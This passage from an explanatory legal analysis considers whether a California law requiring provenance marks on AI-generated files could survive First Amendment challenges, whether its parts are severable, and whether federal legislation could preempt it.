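A company facing a large penalty could argue that the Act violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Legal proceedings had already blocked two of California's three 2024 laws on election deepfakes, according to the Assembly committee's June analysis of SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces. One required large platforms to remove or label such content, and the other banned people from distributing some of it.

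The third law requires disclosures on AI-altered campaign material, and the analysis does not list it as blocked. The Act is closer to that law than to the other two, because it requires factual information about a file's origin and does not ban any content. Courts usually give states more freedom to require factual disclosures from businesses, so a challenge to the marks looks weaker than the challenges to the election laws. An individual who publishes a model as a hobby might have a better case, especially if the mark has to reveal their name.

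If a court struck down part of the Act, the rest might survive. AB 853 has a clause allowing this for its own provisions, including the hosting duty. SB 1000 has no such clause, but courts can separate an invalid provision from the rest of a law without one.

Congress could also override the Act. In late September, according to WilmerHale, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favors industry self-regulation. That endorsement does not change California law, because only a federal statute or an agency rule made under one can displace the Act.

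The effect of such a statute would depend on its wording. A ban on state rules about how companies train models might not affect the marking duty, while a ban on all state regulation of AI would probably remove it, along with any UCL claim based on it. Providers could still require marks in their own licenses, because either version would probably leave ordinary contract law in place.
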